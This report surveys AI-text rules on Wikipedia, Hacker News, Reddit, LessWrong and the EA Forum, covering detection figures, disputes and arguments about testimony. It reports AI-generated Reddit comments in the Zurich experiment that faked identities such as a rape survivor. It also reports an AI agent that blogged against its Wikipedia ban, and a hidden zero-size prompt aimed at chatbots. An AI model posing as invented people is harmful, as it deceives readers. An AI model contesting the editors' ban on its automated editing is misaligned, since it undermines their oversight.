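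The first exception is narrow, according to the information page. Editors may use a model to correct spelling, punctuation and simple formatting, cut redundant words or split an overlong sentence. Having it rephrase a passage counts as rewriting, which the ban covers. Editors need to check even small corrections, because a model may change an odd capital letter that is there for a reason.

Translation carries more risk. A summary of an investigation by 404 Media describes AI translations with swapped sources, added sentences that had no source, or paragraphs sourced from unrelated material. To catch such errors, a translator has to read both languages and compare the translation with the original.

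Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the March guideline, doubted that it would last, because the community had been so divided, according to an extract from 404 Media's report in The Living Library. So far, editors have tightened the rules further. *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026), published in Wikipedia's community newspaper, reports that in August 2026 they extended speedy deletion to "unambiguously LLM-generated pages" and added technical signs for recognising them. How this applies to computer code on the site is still somewhat unclear.

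### Removing an editor's past work

A ban on new AI-generated text doesn't remove the text already in articles, and someone who has pasted in one unchecked paragraph has often pasted in many. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, in force by June 2026, lets editors undo a series of one person's edits without reviewing each one. If that person is the only significant contributor to an article, an editor can instead propose deleting the article. If the deletion notice stays up for five days, an uninvolved administrator checks that the case meets the conditions and then deletes the article.

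For the text to be removed, the person who added it must be blocked for using AI, be inactive, or have disclosed using AI and agreed to a clean-up. Otherwise, editors must agree on a public noticeboard that removal is appropriate. A blocked person must have had time to appeal, usually about a week, and have no appeal pending. In every case, the edits must also match the timing and pattern of other edits that were very likely AI-generated.

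"Inactive" means no more than five edits to articles in the past 30 days. Many occasional contributors fit that description, so the condition protects them very little. Their main protections are the required match with edits that were very likely AI-generated and the public discussion that editors are supposed to link when they remove the text.

Presumptive removal also deletes good work. Suppose a blocked editor added 60 passages and two-thirds would fail verification. Removing them all deletes 40 bad passages and 20 good ones. Separating them would require checking all 60, and volunteers' time is as scarce here as it was on Stack Overflow. Anyone can restore a passage if they first review the text and its sources and then take responsibility for it. Someone will probably restore the good passages on popular subjects, but those on obscure subjects may stay deleted.

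### Comments on talk pages

Every article has a talk page where editors discuss its content. Bjork-James quotes the rule for these pages, which applies to comments that are "obviously generated (not merely refined)" by a language model. Other editors may strike through such a comment or collapse it so that readers have to click to see it. They may also close a formal discussion early if it is irrelevant or disruptive. Someone who keeps posting generated comments may be blocked.

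Editors settle disputes by weighing arguments until they reach a consensus, and a comment that doesn't represent anyone's thoughts is no use for that. The information page gives this as the reason for the rule. The argument from testimony on LessWrong is similar. The rule also saves other editors time, as Stack Overflow's ban was meant to.

People may still use a model to express their own ideas. A non-native speaker can have it check their grammar or translate unfamiliar words, though the page recommends ordinary spelling checkers and translation tools over chatbots. Those tools can also change a comment's meaning, but they are less likely to add an argument the writer didn't have.

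The talk-page rule is looser than the article rule in one respect. Editors may use a model to polish a comment as long as the thoughts are their own, but in an article they may use it only for small corrections to their own wording. An altered word in a comment misrepresents one editor, who can correct it when someone replies, while an altered word in an article can make a supported claim unsupported, and nobody may notice for years.

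### A dispute over a bridge

Suppose an article gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened, but an editor believes it was 1931. The editor asks ChatGPT, gets the same answer, and writes on the talk page, "ChatGPT confirms it was 1931."

The talk-page rule doesn't forbid this comment, because a person wrote it. But the comment gives other editors no reason to change the article, and they can ask for a published source. If the editor had pasted three paragraphs of the chatbot's reasoning as a comment, others could have collapsed that comment. The editor also may not cite ChatGPT as the source for a changed date in the article.

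The editor next asks the chatbot for the source of the date, and it names a history of the county. Wikipedia's essay on responsibly using large language models accepts this way of finding sources if the editor then reads them. The editor borrows the book and finds that construction began in 1931 and the bridge opened in 1932. The book is real and relevant, but it does not support the chatbot's answer. If the editor had cited the book without reading it, the article would have contained a false date with a footnote to a credible source, like the articles that Wiki Education's staff checked.

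Finally, the editor writes, "Construction began in 1931, and the bridge opened the following year," and cites the page in the book. The editor may have a model check the spelling, but not rephrase the sentence. Copying a sentence from the chatbot would break the rule even if it matched the book exactly. If a model generated or modified the text, editors should mention it in the edit summary, a short note attached to each change. Here the chatbot did neither, so the editor has nothing to disclose.

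The last step is almost impossible to enforce, because nobody could have told if the editor had copied a short, correct sentence from the chatbot. But the rule still helped here by leading the editor to check the book, and any later reader can do the same.

### Who has to prove what

When editors suspect that a passage is AI-generated, they may disagree about where it came from or whether it meets Wikipedia's standards, and the burden of proof is different for these two disputes.

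If a model certainly or almost certainly wrote a passage, editors may remove it without first finding a false statement in it. Anyone who wants to keep or restore it must show that it complies with the rules. According to the information page, demanding a list of specific errors may waste effort.

However, anyone who suspects that a chatbot wrote a passage has to establish where it came from. Under the March guideline, sanctions need more evidence than stylistic or linguistic signs, and editors should consider whether the text follows the content policies and what else the person who added it has recently edited. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing notes that models learned from human writing, including Wikipedia; an experienced Wikipedian may therefore write a bit like a chatbot.

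Style is weak evidence that a model wrote an article. Suppose, for illustration, that a model wrote 50 of 1,000 new articles, and that a certain pattern of phrasing appears in 60% of the generated articles and 4% of the others. The pattern then appears in 30 generated articles and 38 that people wrote, so people wrote most of the articles with the pattern, even though it is 15 times as common in generated text. If an editor opens the cited sources and finds that none of them support the text, the case that a model wrote it becomes much stronger, and the editor also has a good reason to remove the text whoever wrote it.

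Wiki Education mostly avoids arguing about who wrote a text. When the AI detector Pangram flags text that a participant has added to an article, staff remove it and ask the participant to quote the source passage that supports each claim. Text that passes this check can be restored, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026). The organisation treats a flag only as a reason to look more closely. Pangram seems to rarely flag ordinary human prose by mistake, and it classed all the student edits from 2015 until ChatGPT's launch as human. It did produce false alarms on bibliographies and outlines.

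Some editors who suspect AI use are less polite. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years' experience describes being wrongly accused of adding generated text to an article and failing to get redress from Wikipedia's arbitration committee or the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site. The same post describes a dispute over the article on Fern Cave, a California site important to the Modoc people, in which the author had to deny four times that they had used AI. The accuser had also hidden text in a comment by setting its font size to zero, so people wouldn't see it but a chatbot would receive it if someone pasted in the comment. The author's reply showed no sign of the hidden text.

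This is one side's account, and its writer was still pursuing a complaint. Still, it shows how little an honest editor can offer in their own defence, because sources can prove that a sentence is accurate but not that a person wrote it. The writer also objects to having their Indigenous knowledge discounted by editors. That problem is older than chatbots and comes from the same demand for published sources that excludes the historian's memory.

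The rules also give people a reason to hide their use of AI. An editor who says that a model wrote a paragraph admits to breaking the guideline and makes the paragraph easier to remove. *Proposed tagging system for AI involvement* (Bayer, 2026) describes a proposal to add AI disclosure to the labels that Wikipedia's software attaches to edits. Labels could work for permitted uses such as translation, but people who have broken the ban are unlikely to label their own edits.

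German Wikipedia, which makes its own rules, also prohibits AI-generated articles, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. The editor who complained of a wrongful accusation calls both editions' policies extreme and mentions credible reports that several German editors left after others unfairly attacked them over supposed AI use. If such departures are common, they seriously harm the site, because it needs experienced editors to check sources.

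### Jimmy Wales's test of ChatGPT

New contributors often submit drafts for volunteers to review, and a rejected draft usually gets a standard message. In July 2025, Wikipedia's founder, Jimmy Wales, suggested that reviewers' software might use a language model to generate personal explanations, which reviewers don't have time to write for everyone, according to 404 Media's *Jimmy Wales Says Wikipedia Could Use AI*. Wales had come across a draft that reviewers had rejected twice with the same message, and he could not tell what was wrong with it. He thought ChatGPT's advice on the draft was "pretty good".

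Other editors pointed out that ChatGPT had recommended a source that wasn't in the draft and confused several basic policies, according to passages of the report that brucethemoose quoted on the forum site Lemmy. It had also recommended press releases, which can't show that a subject deserves an article because they aren't independent. Editors rejected the proposal, according to the title of Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Reject Founder's AI Review Proposal*. One editor argued that even if only 5% of the advice were wrong, newcomers would learn "a skewed version of our policies" and might repeat it elsewhere.

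That argument sets the bar too high, because the standard message also leaves newcomers with wrong ideas about why reviewers rejected their drafts. Advice that was right 95% of the time might well be an improvement. But Wales thought the one reply he shared was good, even though it contained several mistakes, and a newcomer would have been much less likely to notice them. Reviewers could approve each reply before sending it, as raters do with Community Notes, but this would use up the time the standard message saves.

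Wales has since become more cautious about AI in articles. In AFP's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, he says that newer models make things up less often but that the problem remains "very, very bad". He thinks AI could still alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss.

### Uses that editors defend

Many editors who support the ban still want to use models for other work. The strongest example is from Tilman Bayer, who had GPT-5 look for errors in each day's featured article, which editors consider among Wikipedia's best. Over a month, it suggested 56 errors, and Bayer confirmed 38 of them, Bjork-James reports. Having about a third of the claims wrong would be unacceptable in an article, but these were only suggestions for Bayer to check, so the wrong ones took some of his time without putting anything false in front of readers.

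ChatGPT's advice on the rejected draft may have been no less accurate than the suggestions Bayer received. But Bayer could check each suggestion before acting on it, while Wales's proposal would have sent the advice to the people least able to judge it.

Wiki Education encourages participants to use chatbots to find sources and gaps in articles. It asked students in seven classes to fill in a survey whenever they used AI for their Wikipedia work. Students called AI helpful in 87% of the 102 responses, though they may not have noticed all of its mistakes, and some answered several times. None reported using AI to draft text, although any who did would have had good reason not to mention it.

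### How much generated text remains

Researchers ran two detectors on about 3,000 new English articles from August 2024 and flagged roughly 5% of them. They had set the detectors to flag 1% of articles written before GPT-3.5, so perhaps four of those five percentage points reflect generated text. Huang et al. (2026), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, estimated an influence of about 1% in certain categories of articles. The two figures measure different things, since new articles are a small part of the encyclopedia and a model can influence an article's wording without writing it. Neither figure shows whether the March 2026 ban has worked.

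The figures for Wiki Education's students cover a longer period. The share of their added text that Pangram flagged rose after ChatGPT's launch, peaked in spring 2025 and has since fallen to just above 10%. It began to fall when Wiki Education started training students not to paste from chatbots and emailing those whose text Pangram had flagged, which was months before Wikipedia's ban. In autumn 2025, 5% of participants triggered an alert in a live article, while the organisation had expected 25% based on the earlier trend.

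That result is encouraging, but some students may have learned to avoid the detector instead of the chatbot. Wiki Education acknowledges that it has no good way to measure how much generated text Pangram misses. Most newcomers to Wikipedia also have no instructor or staff member checking their edits. Since September 2026, English Wikipedia's editing software has warned people who paste text containing a chatbot's hidden formatting data, but the warning doesn't appear if they retype the text.

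Blocking individual accounts can stop the heaviest users. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes the ban of an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself. The agent had written articles on subjects including AI safety, and it then published blog posts objecting that its edits had cited verifiable sources. Wikipedia requires approval for automated editing whether or not the edits cite such sources.

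Ordinary deletion is less certain to succeed. Wiki Education proposed deleting several articles whose content was entirely made up. Any editor can object to such a proposal by removing the notice from the article, and other editors did this for several of them.

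## Hacker News and Reddit rules on posting chatbot answers

People come to Hacker News to read the comments, whereas Wikipedia's talk pages exist to improve articles, so editors there can ignore a generated comment and go to the sources. In December 2025, the user embedding-shape asked whether Hacker News should forbid replies of the form "I asked Gemini, and Gemini said". The main complaint was that long generated texts got in the way of the ones people had written, rather than that they were wrong.

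A regular user called tptacek replied that Hacker News already forbade chatbot answers. Few newcomers could have known this, because the rule wasn't on the guidelines page.

### A rule outside the guidelines

Around August 2025, the moderator dang explained that Hacker News had never allowed generated comments or bots, even long before ChatGPT. But dang was reluctant to add this to the written guidelines because it arguably followed from the existing ones, the subject was still changing quickly, and the community was handling the problem well without a written rule.

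In the December thread, tptacek compared the guidelines to a constitution and the moderators' comments to court rulings that fill in the details. A page listing every ruling would be so long that nobody would read it, and users would argue over its exact wording.

The user embedding-shape replied that people then learn about a rule only by breaking it or watching someone else break it. Several users thought downvotes were enough, since pasted chatbot answers already got plenty of them. But a downvote doesn't come with a reason, so someone who loses points for pasting a chatbot's answer may conclude that readers disagreed with it, and paste a better one next time. Another user, al_borland, read the guidelines when they joined and changed how they commented as a result.

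There was also a practical worry that a strict ban would forbid posting a chatbot's reply even as evidence. Hacker News users discuss AI constantly, and sometimes the exact reply matters, for example when they disagree about whether a new model can solve a certain puzzle.

### The March 2026 guideline

Hacker News moderators changed their minds within months, and in March 2026 they added a guideline telling users not to post generated or AI-edited comments. usefulposter's thread about it, *Don't post generated/AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans*, drew 1,582 comments in about a day.

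Unlike Wikipedia's talk-page rule, the ban on AI editing makes no exception for polishing one's own thoughts. According to dang, the ban protects the people who use these tools. Users who worried about their English had been running comments through ChatGPT to fix the grammar, and other users had attacked them for posting AI text. The moderators didn't want people punished for trying to improve their contributions.

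The guideline doesn't say what counts as editing. One user asked whether getting synonyms for a word from a chatbot would break it. The moderators prefer to keep their rules imprecise and apply them by intent, and presumably they would treat quoting a chatbot in a discussion about chatbots the same way. The guideline doesn't seem to cover users who defer to a chatbot but restate its answer in their own words, since their comments aren't generated.

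### Should origin matter?

One comment in the March thread, *Opposing the Ban on AI-Generated/Edited Comments on HN*, lists the main objections. It argues that rejecting a good comment because AI helped write it is a fallacy, since an argument's origin doesn't make it worse. It adds that people already use spell-checkers, search engines and friends who proofread, and that if the real problem is shallow comments, the site already bans those.

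Readers can judge some comments without knowing who wrote them, such as those that set out every step of an argument or contain code that anyone can run. A model can even be useful in a discussion by broadening the range of arguments. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports that a bot did this even when people knew it was an AI.

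But readers often rely on knowing who is speaking. "We ran this database for three years and it lost data twice" is useful if an engineer wrote it from experience but not if a model made it up, and the wording is the same either way. Readers also rely partly on the speaker for factual claims they can't easily check.

Whether a chatbot wrote a text also affects how readers can respond to it. Replying to dang in July 2026, a user called grayclhn, who had reviewed hundreds of AI-written documents at work, complained that it was impossible to give useful feedback on them. If a document has a gap, the author may not understand the subject, or may understand it well but have missed the model's mistake, and the two cases need different responses. Another user, tlb, suggested pasting the document into a chatbot and asking it the questions instead of the author, which takes seconds. That works for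 questions about the subject, but a chatbot has no information about why the author left out an obvious alternative.

A third user, baubino, thought none of this mattered because whoever posts a text is responsible for its mistakes. That would solve the problem in principle, but others in the thread said that people who share AI-written projects often shrug off detailed questions about them.

### People who need help with their English

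*Opposing the Ban* also argues that AI editing lets people who aren't fluent in English have their ideas judged on substance. The moderators reply that AI editing currently has the opposite effect, because readers who notice signs of a model stop taking the comment seriously. In July, dang called this a stigma and said readers were developing an "allergy" to prose that sounds generated.

However, the moderators mostly see AI editing that went wrong. A user called BeetleB pointed out that nobody notices it when it works. If 100 people fix their grammar with a model and readers attack five of them, the moderators will hear about the five. BeetleB proposed forbidding users from calling each other's comments AI slop, which would protect the same people and let them keep a tool they find useful. This rule would be hard to combine with a ban because the moderators want users to report generated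 comments. But the moderators could ask for reports by email or through the site's flag button and forbid public accusations, just as the guidelines already forbid insinuations about paid shills.

### False accusations

Public accusations of AI use have become common. *That's AI Slop, You Bot!* (2026) analysed 25 million comments posted on Hacker News and Reddit between 2023 and 2026. The share of these accusations that used a pejorative label rose more than tenfold on both sites, and "slop" made up 94% of the pejorative mentions. Older insults for inauthentic posters, such as "shill", did not become more common, so the rise wasn't just a general increase in suspicion.

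The researchers then compared human comments that had drawn an accusation with similar ones that had not. The features that statistically separate AI text from human text did not predict which human comments people accused, so writers can't protect themselves by avoiding those features. The paper concludes that accusers are policing who belongs in the community rather than screening for AI. That conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the comparison covers only human text and doesn't show how well accusers spot comments that are AI-generated.

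In the July thread, grayclhn wrote a long, friendly reply to a user called westurner, then decided that westurner's comment was "clearly ai-written" and regretted replying. westurner answered, "No, that's not an ai written comment either," and other readers had no way to tell who was right.

### Enforcement and its effect

Hacker News's moderators admit that they can't be certain which comments are generated. In 2023, the moderator dang asked users to flag generated comments and email the moderators, and thought it was still possible to recognise an account that habitually posted them. Around June 2026, dang told a user that several of their comments "got classified as genai", but conceded that it was impossible to know for sure. The moderators used imperfect measures because the site was being flooded and the community felt strongly about it. When they looked into individual cases, they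 found that most of the users had run their text through something like a grammar checker and hadn't thought of it as AI editing.

The rule covers only what people write on Hacker News, not the articles they link to. Many readers object to generated articles too, and dang planned to ask users who flag an article for their reason, with AI generation as one of the options. This seemed to make submitting a generated article an offence, and dang agreed, but the moderators hadn't decided.

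Nobody seems to have measured whether the written rule reduced generated comments, but Marginalia's *New accounts on HN 10x more likely to use EM-dashes* (2026) provides a baseline from February 2026, just before the rule. It compared about 700 recent comments from new accounts with about 700 recent comments in general. Long dashes, arrows and similar symbols, which chatbots use a lot, appeared in 17.47% of the new accounts' comments and 1.83% of the general sample.

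If people with new accounts type these symbols as rarely as everyone else, and generated comments always contain them, about 16% of the new accounts' comments were generated. If only half of generated comments contain the symbols, the figure is about 32%. These are rough estimates, because some newcomers may write differently and some of the comparison comments may also have been generated. Repeating the count now would be of limited use, since anyone trying to avoid detection can delete the dashes.

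### What a pasted answer adds

In the December thread, a user called charcircuit argued that people who ask simple questions are wasting everyone's time, because a chatbot would have answered them instantly. MarkusQ replied that people who ask on a forum probably want something other than a chatbot's answer, just as someone who asks how to make French fries doesn't want directions to the nearest McDonald's.

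Both agree that the person could have asked a chatbot, which limits what a pasted answer can add. How much it adds can be worked out with odds. Suppose a reader of the town forum thinks registration is equally likely to close on October 20 or October 27, and a chatbot that is right on 80% of such questions says October 20. The reader should update as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this answer if it is true / chance of this answer if it is false)

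The old odds are 1 to 1. The answer multiplies them by 0.8/0.2, or 4, giving new odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance that the deadline is October 20. A reader who hasn't asked a chatbot learns something from this answer, but one who has already asked the same chatbot learns almost nothing.

If three sources of this quality independently reach the same answer, the odds that it is right are multiplied by 4 three times, which gives 64 to 1, or about 98%. But if three members quote the same answer from the same model, the chance is still only 80%, because the second and third posts repeat the evidence in the first. A reader who counts them separately will think the chance of error is about 2% when it is 20%.

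Asking the model again is slightly better than copying its answer, because its answers vary. How much better depends on the kind of mistakes it makes, but asking again is more useful for discovering that the model doesn't know than for confirming that it does. Suppose that, out of 100 questions like this, the model always gets 75 right, always gets 15 wrong because its information is outdated, and answers the other 10 at random, getting half of them right. It is then right 80% of the time. Three fresh answers will agree on the first 90 questions and on about 2.5 of the random ones, and the agreed answer will be right on 76.25 of those 92.5 questions. Agreement therefore raises the chance that the answer is right from 80% to only about 82%. If the answers differ, the question must be one of the random ones, and the chance drops to 50%.

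Three different chatbots would fall somewhere between 80% and 98%, probably well short of 98% if they all found the same outdated page.

The person who pastes the answer can make it stronger or weaker evidence than this. A member who wants the deadline to be October 20 can keep asking until the model says so, as people can with Grok. With up to five independent tries, the member would almost certainly get that answer if it were true and would still get it 67% of the time if it were false, so a reader who was 50% sure of that date should become only about 60% sure. A member who checks answers before posting makes them stronger evidence. If they discard three-quarters of the wrong answers and none of the right ones, 80 right and 5 wrong answers remain out of every 100. A posted answer then has a 94% chance of being right, so one careful check helps the reader much more than two more people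 quoting the model would.

A post by a member who checked the chatbot's answer can look exactly like a post by one who didn't. Members can help by saying what they checked and linking to it, but readers can then rely on the link and no longer need the chatbot's paragraphs.

This arithmetic also shows a risk in the Hacker News rule. When people write "I asked the chatbot, and it said", readers can tell that three posts may share one source. If the rule leads people to drop those words and restate the answer as their own, readers lose that warning and are more likely to reach 98% by mistake. The rule works well if people respond by checking the answer or not posting it.

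### How many subreddits have rules about AI?

Reddit is divided into communities called subreddits, whose volunteer moderators write their own rules. For *AI Rules?* (2025), Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues collected these rules in July 2023 and again in November 2024, and compared 227,737 English-language subreddits that appeared both times. They used a language model to sort the rules, after revising its instructions until its labels closely matched their own.

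The share of subreddits with a rule about AI doubled, from 0.6% to 1.2%. The share is low partly because most subreddits are small and more than two-thirds had no published rules. Among those with any rules in 2024, about 4% had one about AI. Among the largest 1% of subreddits, the share with an AI rule rose from 8.4% to 17.1%. The second count is two years old, and the share has probably grown since.

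About 57% of rules about AI concern images or art. Only 6.6% specifically mention text, although general bans on "AI content" presumably cover it too. The study found that, among subreddits with published rules, about 20% of those about art had a rule about AI, compared with about 1% of those about politics and 1% of those about a particular place, so the town forum in the registration example would very likely have had no such rule.

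People in communities without a rule may still disapprove of pasted answers. Lloyd and colleagues think moderators usually write a rule after an incident, so a community where everyone already agrees may never need one. They also looked only at the official list of rules, so they would have missed a policy like the one Hacker News had before March 2026.

More than half of the AI rules (55%) ban AI content outright, and 18% require people to disclose it. When moderators give a reason, it is usually low quality, inauthenticity or low effort, each mentioned in 11% to 13% of the rules. Inauthenticity mostly means doctored photographs, especially of celebrities. Only 0.8% of the rules (about 37 of 4,458) mention inaccuracy, and 0.9% give Hacker News's reason, that a community is for humans. Many rules give no reason, so moderators may worry about accuracy more than these figures suggest. Still,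 moderators clearly did not write the rules mainly to stop people deferring to wrong answers.

### How much generated text is on Reddit

Discussion communities may also have few rules because they had little generated text. In *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli ran an AI-text detector on about 9 million long comments posted in 51 popular subreddits between 2022 and 2024. The monthly share it flagged never exceeded 1.28% in r/politics, but reached 6.33% in r/askscience, where people ask factual questions, and 8.46% in r/teenagers.

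These estimates are deliberately low because the researchers counted a comment only if the detector was very confident, and left out anything under 250 tokens, or very roughly 190 words. A typical "ChatGPT says October 20" comment would have been excluded. Comments that the detector flagged got about as many upvotes as human ones, while Hacker News users say that pasted answers there get heavily downvoted, so readers may downvote generated text only when they recognise it.

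*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) scored 223,775 comments from 149 subreddits and found that machine-written comments had not increased faster in communities where people seek information than in other communities. One detector suggested a relative fall of 5.7%, but a second did not confirm it. Because the study compares the two groups, it would not reveal an increase that affected both equally.

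### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

On the subreddit r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. They award a "delta" to commenters who succeed. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* describes how researchers from the University of Zurich joined these debates from November 2024 to March 2025 without telling anyone, using dozens of accounts to post AI-generated comments.

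The researchers' summary of the study, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), cites warnings that malicious actors could use generated text to manipulate public opinion. The researchers wanted to know how persuasive such text was outside the laboratory. The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments.

A delta is a better measure than an upvote, because it comes from the person whose opinion was at stake. It doesn't show that the new opinion was more accurate, that the person kept it, or that the arguments persuaded them. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, some comments were written as if by a rape survivor, someone who worked with trauma patients, or a Black person who opposed Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed's *How Far Did They Go?* (2026)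 found that more than two-thirds of the comments adopted an identity or appealed to the reader's, and that nearly all included a claim to some kind of authority.

This is a much worse problem than a pasted chatbot answer. Readers could have got the pasted answer from a chatbot themselves, and may discount it for that reason. Nobody would ask a chatbot what it was like to survive a rape, because it has no such experience. Readers gave these comments weight as testimony, but the people supposedly giving it did not exist.

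The researchers told the moderators about the experiment afterwards, as a planned disclosure step. In late April 2025 the moderators told the subreddit's members, who numbered 3.8 million according to Ho (2025). Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* quotes the moderators calling the experiment "psychological manipulation". Nobody had asked the users for consent, and many users had been discussing subjects that mattered to them personally.

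The researchers had read each comment before posting it to keep out harmful or unethical material, but this evidently did not keep out invented trauma. A better defence is that a realistic test needs some secrecy, because people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment, but the test didn't need false life stories. Jones and colleagues also had a model argue for false answers, but their participants had agreed to take part and knew that the adviser might be wrong.

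Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action. The university at first stood by its approval of the study, though it had warned the lead researcher, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). It then told 404 Media that the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the researchers had carried out the study. Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the comments, which made Jaidka and Ahmed's study possible and lets people who awarded a delta check whether they had been arguing with an AI.

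## LessWrong and the EA Forum: testimony, detection and labels

The generated comments on r/ChangeMyView misled people because they described experiences that nobody had had. In 2025, a user called TsviBT argued on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, that text generated by a large language model (LLM) misleads readers in a milder way even when every sentence in it is true. LessWrong's moderators drew on the essay, *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, when they rewrote their rules in March 2026. The EA Forum, where people in the effective altruism movement discuss how to do the most good, had similar worries but adopted a different system.

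### The argument from testimony

TsviBT argues that how people should interpret a text, and how they should deal with its author, depends on the process that produced it. On this view, the process matters even when readers see only the text and someone who thinks quite differently could have written the same one. If a member of the town forum writes that registration closes on October 20, it matters whether that member works at the election office or is guessing.

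It also matters whether the member will take responsibility for the claim. Most of what people tell each other is hard to check, so listeners keep rough track of who has been right about what. They may trust one friend about maths and another about photography. This only works if people accept the blame for their mistakes. Someone who posts a chatbot's claim and, when it turns out to be wrong, says it was only the chatbot's is dishonestly keeping the mistake off their own record.

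Finally, an assertion has to stay open to questions. Listeners may want an example or want to know which part the speaker is least sure of. They may also need to trace a claim to its source. In one of TsviBT's examples, David thinks Alice should be ostracised because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve, David has only one witness. Similarly, when several forum members restate one chatbot's answer, readers have only one source.

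TsviBT then claims that the models of 2025 had no mind of the relevant kind behind their words, so nobody should share generated text as if a person had written it. Commenters disputed the claim about minds more than anything else in the essay, and some pointed to models that look things up and correct their own work. But the conclusion doesn't depend on that claim, since TsviBT adds that even if models do have minds, their text is still not the testimony of the person who posts it. LessWrong's moderators rely only on this weaker claim.

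The essay also argues that there is never a good reason to post generated text as one's own. If nothing in the text is surprising, there is little point in posting it. If something is surprising and the poster hasn't investigated it, they don't know enough to post it, and if they have, they could write something better themselves. But some people who have investigated a subject probably can't write about it better than a model can. A researcher with poor English, for example, may understand a result but explain it badly. TsviBT would still prefer the clumsy version, because readers can often work out what a struggling writer meant, while a model's rewrite may have removed that meaning.

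### Proofs, mixed drafts and ghostwriters

Readers don't have to rely on anyone's testimony to accept a proof that a computer has checked. One commenter on TsviBT's essay compared two imaginary posts, one containing a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture and the other a collection of Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses. The conjecture is a famous claim about what happens when you repeatedly halve a number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd. The number is as valuable as ever if a model produced it, because anyone can verify it, but the accounts are worthless if a model produced them.

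Testimony therefore matters more when a claim is harder to check. Generated text about a registration deadline may not be testimony, but readers hardly need testimony if the post links to the election office's page, where they can check the date.

Much AI-assisted writing also mixes human and AI text. The same commenter discussed a LessWrong post that the moderators had already singled out as especially good. Its author had generated it with Claude and then edited it substantially. The post contained first-person remarks, including one about spending time online unsupervised as a teenager, which would have been a serious problem if Claude had made them up. The author then published the draft from before Claude's involvement, and it contained the same remarks word for word. Readers of the finished post couldn't have known that. TsviBT accepts that the objection applies less the more a person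 changes the text.

People can also vouch for text they didn't write. Lawyers often draft witness statements, and the witness who signs one is responsible for it. Another reply to TsviBT compared chatbots to ghostwriters and suggested that ghostwriting had never been a problem for forums because it cost so much more.

Someone who has checked a generated text, believes it and can answer questions about it meets two of TsviBT's demands, since they have staked their reputation and can be questioned. Readers still can't see how that person thinks, which matters in a conversation but much less in a set of instructions. The disagreement is then about whether people who say they stand behind a generated text actually do.

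### Freiman's "AI-testimony"

Philosophers have mostly held that only people can testify. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) finds three assumptions behind this view. The first is that a testifier must intend to tell someone something. The second is that others must be able to judge the testifier as a rational and responsible agent. Sanford Goldberg has pointed out that when a computer gives out false information, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program. The third is that listeners must be able to trust the testifier in a way that allows for betrayal, and on Annette Baier's account objects can't betray us.

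These assumptions make it hard to describe what happens when people learn things from machines. Elizabeth Fricker calls automated announcements at railway stations "fake testimony", yet accepts that passengers have good reason to believe them. Freiman agrees that chatbots lack intentions and can't bear responsibility, and proposes a separate category called AI-testimony, with three conditions:

- The output states a proposition, or the listener can infer one from it.
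- An AI generated the output and an algorithm delivered it, with no other person directly involved.
- Receiving it feels similar to receiving testimony from a person, which is a matter of degree.

A defibrillator's recorded instructions don't count as the machine's own testimony, because people composed them in advance. A text message from your brother that your phone reads aloud doesn't count either, because the testimony is his.

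By these conditions, Grok's replies on X are probably AI-testimony, at least for the person who asked. A chatbot's answer that someone pastes into a thread probably isn't, because that person chose and posted it. But it isn't ordinary testimony either, unless they vouch for it. Pasted answers may annoy people so much because readers can't tell who is responsible for them.

Freiman also discusses the problem of "many hands". So many people and organisations help to produce a chatbot's output that it is hard to say who is responsible when it is false, and the concept of AI-testimony does not settle that question. The problem is easier for a forum, which can hold the member who posted the answer responsible, as LessWrong tried to do in 2025.

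### One minute per 50 words

*Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025) barred first-time writers from using AI text. Established users could use it if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute per 50 words, leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and avoid typical chatbot style. They could also put unedited AI text in a labelled section that readers had to click to open.

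At that rate, a 2,000-word post takes 40 minutes. Most adults could read it in about eight, so the author has time for roughly five readings, or fewer if they make changes. That is enough time to notice a sentence they disagree with, but often not enough to check a surprising fact. Moderators could see a post's style but not how long its author had spent on it. They later admitted that this part of the guideline had become a de facto ban, which they enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on everyone else.

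An unusual exception in the 2025 policy, still in force, lets an AI agent post without a human collaborator if it has information that isn't widely known and has thought carefully about why publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects. This fits the weaker version of TsviBT's argument, because nobody else would be presenting the agent's words as their own.

### Labelled blocks and automatic rejection

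The March 2026 policy, announced in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, requires authors to put what it calls "LLM output" in a block that names the model. The moderators' reason is close to TsviBT's. It is bad for both reader and author if the reader asks why the author is so confident about something when the author didn't write the sentence and isn't confident.

The definition of LLM output includes text that a model wrote, even if a person edited it afterwards, and text that a person wrote and a model substantially edited. It excludes a person's text that a model lightly edited, computer code, and facts or arguments that an author found with a model's help but put in their own words. This is more permissive than Hacker News's ban on AI-edited comments and stricter than Wikipedia's talk-page rule, which lets editors use a model to polish their own thoughts.

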